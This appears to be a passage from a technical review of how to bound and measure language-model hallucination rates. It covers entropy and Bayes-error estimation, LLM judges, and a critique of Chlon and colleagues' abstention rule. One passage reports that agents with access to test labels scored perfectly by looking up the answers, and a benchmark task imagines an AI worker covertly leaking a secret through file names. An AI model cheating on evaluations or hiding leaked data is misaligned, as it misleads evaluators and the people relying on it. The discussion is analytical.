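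Even someone who knows P exactly and has N samples from Q cannot certify that the KL divergence D(P‖Q) exceeds ln N nats, which is 19.9 bits for a million samples. The samples could also have come from a mixture that draws from P with probability 1/N and from Q otherwise. The KL divergence of P from this mixture is at most ln N, and N samples from the mixture include no draws from P at least a quarter of the time.

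The theorem no longer applies if the analyst can assume something about the distribution, such as a short list of possible outcomes. With 365 dates, for example, the mutual information cannot exceed 8.51 bits. An analyst can also give up the guarantee that the estimate is a lower bound. McAllester and Stratos train one model to predict X alone and another to predict X from Y, and take the difference between their losses. On artificial data with 106.3 nats of mutual information, their estimate was 104.2 nats, while a popular method that does give a lower bound reached only 4.85 nats, the logarithm of its batch size. On pairs of related news articles, their estimate was 120 bits. On shuffled pairs, where the true value is about zero, it was −2.4 bits. An error of that size is harmless for news articles but not for a birthday, where a 2.5-bit difference can mean an 82% error rate instead of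 certainty.

### A floor needs the opposite bound

Fano's inequality gives a lower bound on error only when combined with a lower bound on H(X|Y), the uncertainty about the answer that remains once the prompt is known. Sampling fails to provide that bound even when there are few possible answers. Suppose a test set contains a million different prompts, each with one correct date, and the dates look random. The prompts may carry no information about the dates. Or a fixed table, filled in at random beforehand, may assign a date to every possible prompt, in which case the prompt determines the answer and the entropy is zero. If no prompt repeats, both cases produce the same data, so a lower bound that must hold for every table can only be zero.

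Upper bounds on entropy are much easier to obtain, because the average log-loss of any model on fresh data provides one. McAllester and Stratos point out that proving a large lower bound would mean proving that no future model, however intelligent, could predict the data much better.

There are two ways around this. One is to assume that unseen facts follow no pattern, which rules out learning the table from examples and lets the Good–Turing estimate serve as a lower bound. The other is to collect several independent answers to the same question and measure how often they disagree.

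### Entropy when many answers are possible

The second way can require a very large number of answers. *Minimax rates of entropy estimation on large alphabets via best polynomial approximation* proves that estimating the entropy of a distribution over k outcomes to within ε nats takes a number of samples of the order of the larger of

(ln k)²/ε² and k/(ε ln k).

With a million possible answers and a tolerance of 0.1 nats, this is about 720,000 samples, ignoring constants. With fewer than about k/ln k samples, which is 72,000 in this example, no method is accurate for every distribution. The obvious method, computing the entropy of the observed frequencies, needs about ten million samples for the same tolerance. It assigns zero probability to answers missing from the sample, so it underestimates the entropy.

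For free-form answers, k is very large. Ten-word answers drawn from a vocabulary of 1,000 words give k = 10³⁰, so k/ln k is about 10²⁸. This is a worst-case requirement, and most questions have far fewer plausible answers than possible strings, especially if different wordings of the same answer count as one.

Semantic entropy measures how much a model's answers to the same question vary in meaning. Kuhn and colleagues introduced it in 2023 as a warning sign for hallucination. A developer samples several answers, uses another model to check which ones imply each other, groups those together, and computes the entropy of the groups' shares. If ten answers to a birthday question fall into groups of six, three and one, the semantic entropy is 1.30 bits.

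The entropy of ten sampled answers cannot exceed log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits, but a model that guesses evenly among 365 dates has an entropy of 8.51 bits. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (McCabe, Melamed and colleagues, 2025) confirms that the usual ten samples underestimate entropy, and proposes a correction that estimates how many meanings the sample missed. The corrected estimate was closer than the uncorrected one to the reference value in all 20 combinations of model and dataset. The reference value was an estimate from 100 samples, because the true value is unknown.

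### A model's uncertainty is not the world's

Semantic entropy measures how much the model's answers vary, whereas the error floor depends on how uncertain the right answer is given the evidence. Either can be zero when the other is large, so even a perfect measurement of semantic entropy would not give the error floor.

A model that has learned a misconception repeats it. *Semantic Energy* (2025) describes a model that gives five wrong answers with the same meaning, so its semantic entropy is zero. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports that on TruthfulQA, a test of popular misconceptions, a wrong answer had higher semantic entropy than a right one only 58% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Classifiers that use the model's internal activations reached 77% to 92%. *Position* argues that most uncertainty methods for language models measure the consistency of a model's answers and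 so cannot detect errors that the model repeats.

A model's answers can also vary when the question determines the correct one. When asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 sometimes answered two and sometimes three. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's choice of words more random, increases semantic entropy without changing the evidence.

Uncertainty is also hard to estimate for questions with several right answers. In *The Illusion of Certainty* (2025), Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues built two sets of ambiguous questions with reference distributions over the answers. Uncertainty estimators that worked well on unambiguous questions performed close to randomly on these. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) offers an explanation based on tests of Gemma-3-12B. A model can consistently answer one reading of an underspecified question, so the measured uncertainty is low even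 though the question is ambiguous.

### Bayes error from repeated labels

When several people label the same item, their disagreement gives a more direct estimate of the Bayes error, the lowest achievable error rate. If the right answer to a yes-or-no question is "yes" with probability η given the evidence, the best guess is wrong with probability min(η, 1−η). *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?* (2022) proves that averaging this quantity over a sample gives an unbiased estimate of the Bayes error if the labels are the true values of η.

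In practice, the share of annotators who say "yes" replaces η, which makes the error estimate too low on average. Suppose η is 0.6, so the true error is 40%. With three annotators per question, the average estimate is 24%, because the annotators often all agree by chance. With 50 annotators, it is 39.5%. With one, it is always zero, as it is for prompts that never repeat.

Mistakes by annotators can instead push the estimated floor too high. If each of many annotators independently mislabels 5% of items whose right answers are certain, the estimated floor is about 5% and the true one is zero. A system with a 1% error rate would then seem to beat the best possible rule. Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration*, found a similar problem in images sorted into animals and other objects, with about 50 labels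 each. They prove that using so few labels biases the estimate downward by at most 0.28 percentage points. Yet the estimated floor was above the 0.05% error of an existing vision model. The annotators had judged shrunken images, whereas the original labels came from a process that started with the full-size ones, so the annotators' doubts overstated the uncertainty in those labels.

Calibrating the labels does not necessarily solve this. If half the images show animals and every image gets the label "50% animal", the labels are perfectly calibrated and imply a floor of 50%, even if every image is unambiguous. Ushio and colleagues prove that isotonic calibration, which adjusts probabilities while keeping their order, converges on the right floor if each item has one label drawn from the true distribution and the original labels rank the items correctly. Their results cover questions with two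 possible answers.

With few annotators, the choice of estimator can decide whether a system looks optimal. In *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation*, Inoshita (2026) studied GoEmotions, a set of online comments with an average of 3.4 emotion labels each. With seven categories, a standard classifier had an error rate of 38.8%. The lowest achievable error rate was 25.8% according to one estimator and 39.1% according to another, so the classifier was either 13 points from the optimum or already at it. After allowing for annotators' mistakes, Inoshita concludes only that at least about 33% of the classifier's error is unavoidable. GPT-4o-mini, the one large language model in the study, had an error rate of 52.6%, and the unavoidable share of that ranged from 29% to 73% across two of the estimators.

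Human labels suit emotions better than facts, because what a comment expresses depends partly on what readers think. Annotators who can look up the answer to a factual question will nearly all agree, so the floor is near zero for anyone with the same sources. Their agreement can't be used to estimate the floor for a model that has only its weights and the prompt. Annotators without sources would disagree, but their disagreement would reflect what they happen to remember. Estimating the model's floor would require labels that exactly match the uncertainty left by the model's own evidence, and people cannot supply these.

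### The system's own error rate

Measuring a system's hallucination rate is simpler but still takes a lot of data when the rate is low. With n independent answers, a 95% interval for a rate r is about r ± 1.96 √(r(1−r)/n). At r = 1%, an interval of ±0.2 percentage points requires about 9,500 answers. A system with 76% coverage would need about 12,500 questions to produce that many. If a test of 300 answers finds no errors, the true rate could still be as high as 1% at 95% confidence.

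These figures assume a perfect grader, and developers often use another language model as the judge. Suppose the judge flags a share s of the false answers and wrongly flags a share f of the true ones. The measured hallucination rate is then

r·s + (1−r)·f.

If 1% of answers are false, a judge that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 2% of true answers gives an estimated error rate of 2.9%. Most of the flagged answers are correct, because true answers outnumber false ones by 99 to 1.

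*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng et al., 2025) recommends a correction from 1978, which for hallucination rates subtracts f from the measured rate and divides by s − f. This gives exactly 1% in the example, but f and s must be estimated from human-checked answers, and the interval must include the uncertainty in both. If humans check 500 true answers to estimate f, the uncertainty in f alone contributes about ±1.4 points, more than the rate itself. Reducing it to ±0.2 points takes about 24,000 checked answers. At such low rates, it would take less work to have humans grade 9,500 answers directly.

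The correction also magnifies the error from wrongly assuming that a judge has the same error rates for two models. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that if an evaluator uses the same correction for both, the resulting bias grows in proportion to 1/(s − f). On biology questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro, one judge had an estimated s − f of 0.18 for answers by Gemma 3 12B and 0.53 for answers by Qwen 2.5 7B. A shared correction produced a confident estimate that the wrong model was more accurate. A method for reducing hallucination may cause the same problem, since the errors that remain can be harder to spot than the ones it removes. To compare a system before and after such a change, evaluators therefore need to check the judge separately on each version.

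### Tasks with known probabilities

Experimenters can invent a task whose floor can be computed rather than estimated. *ProbabilityBench* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) contains three such tasks, built from short memos about peer review, loan defaults and secret messages. In the last one, an AI worker may have leaked a secret letter by writing it at a fixed position in a 16-letter file name. The worker does this half the time. Otherwise all 16 letters are random, and the letter at that position matches the secret by accident once in 26 times. When the secret is known and the letter matches, the probability of a leak is 26/27. The best rule is to answer "leak" whenever there is a match. This rule errs only on accidental matches, so the Bayes error is ½ × 1/26, or 1.9%. If the memo narrows the secret only to a range of up to eight letters, the Bayes error rises to 14.5%.

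Dai and colleagues had the exact probabilities, so they could score 16 models by their KL divergence from those probabilities, the part of the log-loss that a better predictor could avoid. More evidence did not always reduce this divergence. When the number of example memos about peer review rose from none to 50, the divergence of GPT-5.6 Luna increased from 0.20 to 0.41 nats.

Known floors also expose cheating. Agents with access to the test labels achieved perfect scores, which no honest method could be expected to do, and their programs often looked up the answers. The same predictions were worse than the optimum when scored against the true probabilities. Known floors also make it possible to test estimators of the Bayes error. Two standard methods that infer it from similar examples often overestimated it even with 4,000 samples, which on real data would make a mediocre system look nearly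 optimal.

The Bayes error in this benchmark is that of a predictor that knows how the invented world works, while the models had to infer this from a few examples. Part of the gap between the models' error and the Bayes error therefore comes from missing information rather than poor use of the information they had.

Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, remove this ambiguity with tasks in which the best prediction from the examples is known. In one, a random rule pairs each of 20 inputs with a different output. After ten pairs, the next output is equally likely to be any of the ten left, so its entropy is 3.32 bits and the forced error is 90%. A new rule is drawn each time from about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possibilities, so a model cannot have memorised it. A transformer with 2.7 million parameters came within 0.0008 nats of the exact distribution on average,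 so it is close to optimal on this task despite its high error rate.

This calculation requires a known prior, which real questions lack, and nobody knows how much a large model's weights already contain about a particular question. Experimenters can plant invented facts in a model's training data, much as Guo and Li did with random strings, and compute a floor for those facts. But applying that floor to a deployed system would require knowing what share of its users' questions resemble questions about the invented facts.

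## A published claim examined: the information budget rule of Chlon and colleagues

In the September 2025 preprint of *Predictable Compression Failures*, Chlon and colleagues claimed that transformers reach information-theoretic optimality when averaged over evidence orderings. In the revised version, published at ICML 2026, they kept the central inequality and the rule for declining to answer, but claimed much less for them.

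### From all hallucination to checkable decisions

In the preprint's general account, hallucinations occur predictably whenever a model has less information than a reliable answer needs. The ICML version covers only decisions with a checkable outcome, such as whether a set of documents supports or refutes a claim. It also requires a reference that supplies the right answer or checks the model's, such as a database lookup, a unit test or a human reviewer. It keeps the optimality theorem, but adds the word "conceptual" to the heading and a warning that ordinary deployed transformers do not literally work this way.

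Chlon and colleagues give several reasons for limiting their claims to yes-or-no questions. Their rule compares the model's probabilities with the true ones, and for a yes-or-no question the true probability is a single number, so nobody has to write down a distribution over all possible texts. Having only two outcomes also avoids disputes about grading and makes the effect of evidence order easier to isolate. They acknowledge that many open-ended questions have no reference before the model answers, and in a lay summary they add that the goal is "not to solve all hallucination in open-ended generation". The preprint's experiments already used only yes-or-no questions, so the revision mostly changes the claims to match what was tested.

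### What the optimality theorem assumes

Let T be the evidence with its order ignored, and Y the right answer. The theorem splits a model's log-loss, averaged over orderings of the evidence, into two parts:

average log-loss = H(Y|T) + average KL divergence of the model from the truth.

The first part is a lower bound, because no predictor that sees only this evidence can have a lower expected log-loss. A model reaches this bound only if the second part is zero. Chlon and colleagues consider models that run on several orderings and average the probabilities, and they assume that this family contains the true distribution. If it does, some member is optimal. The theorem does not show that any trained transformer meets the assumption, and it concerns log-loss, not the share of answers that are false.

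The paper also claims near-optimality "within the permutation family", which concerns only how the predictions from different orderings are weighted. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.6 with one ordering and 0.4 with another. Equal weights give 0.5, and no choice of weights can give more than 0.6. Chlon and colleagues compared equal weights with the best weights they could find, using one set of weights for all items with the same number of documents. The best weights lowered the loss by less than 0.0001 nats per token, so equal weighting is close to the best fixed weighting for these models. A better model could exceed the 0.6 limit, for example by giving the right answer a probability of 0.99 with both orderings.

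The same comparison includes a loss labelled as the best single ordering, chosen with hindsight and described as a lower bound. For Qwen2-7B this loss is 0.3707, higher than the mixture's 0.2666. That cannot happen if the best ordering was chosen separately for each item, because the highest of several probabilities is at least their average. The difference, 0.1041, equals the average gain from mixing that the paper reports elsewhere, and the same is true of the figures for Llama-3.1-8B. The column therefore seems to contain the average loss of a single ordering. A true best-ordering loss would be no higher than the mixture's, and would show how much choosing orderings better could improve on the mixture.

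### Deriving the inequality

The answer-or-decline rule is based on a different result, which Chlon and colleagues call the Expectation-level Decompression Law. In what follows, P is the reference distribution over outputs, S₁, S₂, … are the model's distributions under different orderings, and S̄ is their average. A is an event such as "the answer is correct", with probability p under P and q̄ under S̄.

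The first step uses convexity. For any output y, the average of −ln S(y) over orderings is at least −ln S̄(y), because the curve −ln x bends upwards. With probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, for example, the average of the logarithms is 1.20, while −ln 0.5 is 0.69. Weighting by P(y) and summing over outputs gives

average D(P‖S) ≥ D(P‖S̄).

The second step is data processing. Merging all outputs into "A" and "not A" can only lower the KL divergence, because the full divergence equals the divergence between the merged distributions plus terms for the differences within each group, and none of those terms can be negative. Writing Δ for the average divergence on the left,

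Δ ≥ d(p‖q̄), where d(p‖q) = p ln(p/q) + (1−p) ln((1−p)/(1−q)).

The proof is correct. Chlon and colleagues call the law an immediate consequence of these two facts and regard the rule they build on it as their contribution.

### The budget, the required budget and their ratio

Δ is the "information budget". The required budget is d(p*‖q_lo), where p* is the target reliability and q_lo is the lowest probability the model gave the event under any ordering. This required budget is called Bits-to-Trust, although it is measured in nats. The Information Sufficiency Ratio (ISR) is Δ divided by the required budget. The system answers if the ISR is at least 1 and otherwise declines.

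In Chlon and colleagues' worked example, the target is 95% and the measured budget is 2.0 nats. If the lowest probability is 10%, the required budget is 1.994 nats, so the ratio of measured to required budget is just above 1 and the system answers. If one ordering lowers the probability to 2%, the required budget rises to 3.519 nats, the ratio falls to 0.57 and the system declines.

The budget of 2.0 nats is hypothetical. It could not come from a reference that is certain of the event, because with p = 1 the inequality requires a budget of at least −ln q̄, which is 2.303 nats when the average probability is 10%.

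### A bound on divergence, not on other methods

The Decompression Law gives the smallest possible divergence between one model and one reference when the reference assigns an event probability p and the model assigns it probability q̄. If the model assigns the right answer a 10% chance and the reference assigns it 100%, the divergence is at least 2.303 nats. The law does not limit the error of every method, so it doesn't rule out that another model, given the same documents, could assign the right answer a 99% chance.

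The inequality does limit methods that must keep a model's output distribution within a fixed number of nats of the original. Chlon and colleagues calculate that such a method, starting from a 10% chance of success, can reach at most 49.5% with 0.5 nats, 68.9% with 1 nat and 95.1% with 2 nats. With 2.303 nats it can reach 100%. These limits would imply a lower bound on error for fine-tuning that has to stay close to the base model, but they don't apply to retrieval or to a better model.

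The paper also uses this calculation to derive a "risk of hallucination", the failure rate that remains after using the whole budget. If the reference is certain of the right answer, the budget is always enough to reach a 100% success rate, so the calculated risk before clipping is zero for every model, however poor.

### Checking the rule by arithmetic

The rule is easy to test in its simplest setting, with one ordering, no clipping and a gold label, meaning a reference that gives the right answer a probability of 1. If the model gives the right answer probability q, the budget is −ln q. With a 95% target, the rule gives:

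| Model's probability of the right answer | Budget (nats) | Required (nats) | ISR | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 6.91 | 6.36 | 1.09 | answer |
| 0.02 | 3.91 | 3.52 | 1.11 | answer |
| 0.10 | 2.30 | 1.99 | 1.15 | answer |
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.49 | 1.40 | answer |
| 0.90 | 0.105 | 0.017 | 6.3 | answer |
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 0.041 | 0.24 | decline |

The system answers for every q up to the 95% target, because the budget measures the distance from q to certainty, while the required budget measures the shorter distance from q to 95%. It therefore answers even when the model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being right.

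Above the target, the formula makes the gate decline to answer once q exceeds about 98.1%, because d(p*‖q) grows again when q moves past p*. The paper's conservative guarantee covers only probabilities up to the target. An appendix table in Chlon and colleagues lists a required budget of zero when the average probability is 1.000, which suggests that in practice they set the budget to zero above the target. If so, the gate would answer every question in this setting.

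The paper clips each ordering's contribution at 6 nats, but this changes little. With one ordering, the gate then declines only when q is below about 0.15%.

Using several orderings matters much more, because the budget averages over them while the required budget depends on the worst. Suppose five orderings give the right answer a 90% chance and a sixth gives it 2%. The budget is 0.74 nats and the requirement is 3.52, so the system declines, even though the model gives the right answer a 75% chance on average. If all six orderings give it 2%, the requirement is still 3.52 nats but the budget rises to 3.91, so the system answers. With a gold label as the reference, the system mainly detects disagreement between orderings and, like semantic entropy, misses errors that a model repeats.

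The ICML version's first recipe for deployment has a further problem because it defines q as the probability of "yes" even when the reference answer is "no". In that case, the recipe as written makes the system decline when the model correctly gives "yes" only 5% probability, because the budget of 0.05 nats is below the required 2.65. The system answers when the model wrongly gives "yes" 90% probability, because the budget of 2.30 nats exceeds the required 0.02.

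Some entries in the published table of decisions do not follow this arithmetic. Where the average probability is 0.000, the table lists a budget of 0.83 nats, a requirement of 5.29 nats and a refusal. The formula gives a budget of about 6 nats after clipping, which is enough to answer. Where the average is 1.000, the table lists a budget of 2.95 nats, but the formula gives almost none. Even so, the table includes a decision to answer at an average probability of only 0.167, with a 95% target.

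### Three experiments

Chlon and colleagues tested the theory on 3,059 yes-or-no items that they built from four question-answering datasets and a set of controls with missing or outdated evidence. Each item has 3 to 60 short passages, some of which support the answer while others are distractors.

**Order sensitivity.** The first experiment gave Qwen2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B each item in 16 orderings, made by dividing the passages into six bands and shuffling within each. One of the paper's theorems puts an upper limit on how far the model's probability moves between orderings. This limit grows with the logarithm of the number of passages if moving a passage by one place has less effect further down the list. The measured shifts fitted a logarithmic curve moderately well, with R² values of 0.74 and 0.52. The published slope for Qwen, 0.377, is hard to interpret. With natural logarithms it implies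 a rise of 1.13 between 3 and 60 passages, but the average deviation of a probability from its mean cannot exceed 0.5. Larger models had much smaller slopes, such as 0.0082 for gpt-4.1-mini.

Averaging the probabilities from the different orderings lowered the log-loss by 0.104 nats per token for Qwen and 0.010 for Llama. The convexity step above guarantees that, for any model, averaging does at least as well as a typical single ordering. These gains therefore cannot show that either model is close to optimal, although the preprint presents them as support for its optimality theorem. They do show that the order of the evidence affected Qwen about ten times as much as Llama.

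The second experiment used items with exactly four passages and randomly varied how many of them supported the answer, from none to three. With three supporting passages instead of none, the share of questions answered rose by 37.5 percentage points and the accuracy of those answers rose by 45.6 points. Hallucination fell by a fitted 12.7 percentage points per nat of change in the budget, and by 11.0 points in a repeat on Llama-3.1-8B. Because the number of passages stayed fixed, this is good evidence that relevant text helps. Expressing the effect per nat assumes that supporting text affects hallucination only through the budget, which the experiment did not test.

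The preprint reports a correlation of +0.80 between the number of supporting passages and the budget. The ICML version reports −0.80, with the budget falling by about 1.125 nats as support rises from none to three passages. The fall fits the formula, since a model that gives the right answer a higher probability is closer to the reference. But this means that a larger budget indicates a worse model, so a gate that requires a large budget no longer has the meaning that the preprint gave it. Hassana Labs' *When AI fails, and why*, a page from the nonprofit lab that Leon Chlon founded, still describes ISR as the bits that the evidence supplies divided by the bits that a trustworthy answer needs, but the formula with a gold label does not measure the bits that the evidence supplies.

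**The audit.** For the third experiment, Chlon and colleagues fine-tuned one model, Gemma-2-9B, on the four question-answering datasets and applied the gate to 528 held-out items. They used six orderings and fixed the threshold, the clipping and the random seeds in advance. The preprint gives these results:

| Measure | Result | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | near 0% | 0.0–0.7% |
| Abstention | 24.1% | 20.6–27.9% |
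| Accuracy on attempts | 80.5% | 76.8–83.8% |

If the model declined 24.1% of 528 items, it answered about 401, and at 80.5% accuracy about 78 of those answers were wrong. Zero hallucinations in 528 items would give the interval of 0.0–0.7%. Both results can hold only if the audit's definition of "hallucination" excludes most wrong answers. The preprint attributes the near-zero figure to "calibrated refusal", so the term probably means answering when the evidence is insufficient, while errors made with sufficient evidence count only against accuracy. The error rate among answered items is 19.5%, at 76% coverage.

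The audit computed the budget from gold labels. A method with the same labels could output them and make no errors or abstentions, so the gate's gap from the optimum is 19.5 percentage points in error and 24 points in coverage. Without the labels, the fair comparison is with the best rule that uses only the question, the evidence and the model's probabilities. Nobody has computed the lowest error such a rule could achieve on these items, and the gate could not run as specified without the labels.

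The preprint also doesn't compare the gate with a simpler method, Chow's rule applied to the averaged probability. Chlon and colleagues say they omitted rival detectors and curves of error against coverage because those measure how well a method spots errors afterwards, whereas they are asking how much information an answer needs beforehand. But the gate answers or refuses like any other abstention method, so a curve of error against coverage would still show whether it declines the right questions.

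### What the software uses instead of a reference

The released software has no gold labels. Instead, according to SourcePulse's *hallbayes*, a summary of the original calculator, it compares the model's behaviour on the full prompt with its behaviour on weakened copies. To make these copies, the program erases the evidence if there is any, and otherwise masks names, numbers and titles. As in the preprint, the budget rises when the evidence changes the model's behaviour.

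deepset's *Calculating a Hallucination Score with the OpenAIChatGenerator* shows the calculator at work on GPT-4o. The logs record the model's decision as "answer" or "refuse", so the calculator apparently tracks whether the model is willing to answer, not whether it is right. Asked who won the 2019 Nobel Prize in Physics, with a press release as evidence, the model answered correctly. The budget was 12 nats, the requirement 1.89 and the ratio 6.3, so the program approved the answer. Yet its own risk bound for that answer was 54%.

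The likely cause is that the program applies a minimum to one of two probabilities but not to the other. The printed requirement of 1.8947 nats corresponds to a lowest probability of 1/9, while the printed risk bound of 0.541 corresponds to an average probability of about 10⁻¹², and an average cannot be lower than the lowest value. For a question about the 2022 prize with the same documents, the budget was zero and the program correctly refused. The company deepset has since archived the package containing the calculator and did not adopt it into the main version of its software framework, Haystack.

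Measuring how much the evidence changes a model's behaviour can be useful, but it does not show whether the answer is true, because a false document can change the answer as much as a true one. Removing the evidence may also change nothing if the model already answers reliably without it. SourcePulse reports unexpected refusals on arithmetic for roughly this reason.

Later tools from the same team check individual claims. Hassana Labs' *pythea* removes the evidence that a model cites for a claim and measures the change in confidence. According to the tool's documentation, no change means that the model was "confabulating", although the model might also have learned the fact in training. Karim and colleagues use the term "pseudo-prior information budgets" for what seems to be the same approach. leochlon's *Berry* describes the current program as a set of verification tools for coding assistants.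 The program needs the probabilities of individual tokens, so it supports OpenAI-compatible services and Gemini but not Anthropic's models.

### The authors' defence

Chlon and colleagues anticipate the objection that their rule is circular. They reply that the effects of order, averaging and supporting evidence do not depend on the ISR, and that they fixed the threshold of 1 before scoring. In the audit, 96.2% of items fell on the expected side of the threshold. They argue that the other 3.8% could not have fallen on the wrong side if the rule were true by definition.

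This answers the objection that the audit had to succeed, and fixing the settings in advance prevents the researchers from choosing a flattering threshold afterwards. But it does not justify the threshold. The inequality gives a budget that is necessary for the reference to reach a given reliability, while the gate uses that budget as if it were sufficient for the model to answer reliably. A model can meet the budget by being far from the truth, as the arithmetic with a single ordering showed.

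Hassana Labs acknowledges the lost coverage under the heading "Where it stops working", reporting that the gate also dropped 10–20% of good claims in later tests. The ICML version's stated aim is a usable rule for checkable decisions, so the gate no longer needs to be optimal. For that aim, the missing evidence is a comparison with simpler rules at the same coverage.

### An optimality claim with a matching bound

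Work on compressing language models includes a claim of the stronger kind. Developers often store each weight in fewer bits, which slightly changes every layer's output. An algorithm presented at ICML 2026 comes within 0.255 bits of the information-theoretic limit for this problem, regardless of how the layer's inputs are correlated. The same work proves that GPTQ, a popular alternative, can be arbitrarily far from the limit.

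This claim comes with a specified problem, a lower bound that covers every compression scheme, and a gap stated in the same units as the bound. If the algorithm uses 2 bits per weight, for instance, no scheme could match its accuracy with fewer than about 1.745. The difference of 0.255 bits is ½ log₂(πe/6), the classical loss from rounding numbers one at a time instead of jointly. But the theorem limits the change in a layer's output, which puts no limit on hallucination. A model that confidently repeats a misconception would keep doing so even after perfect compression.
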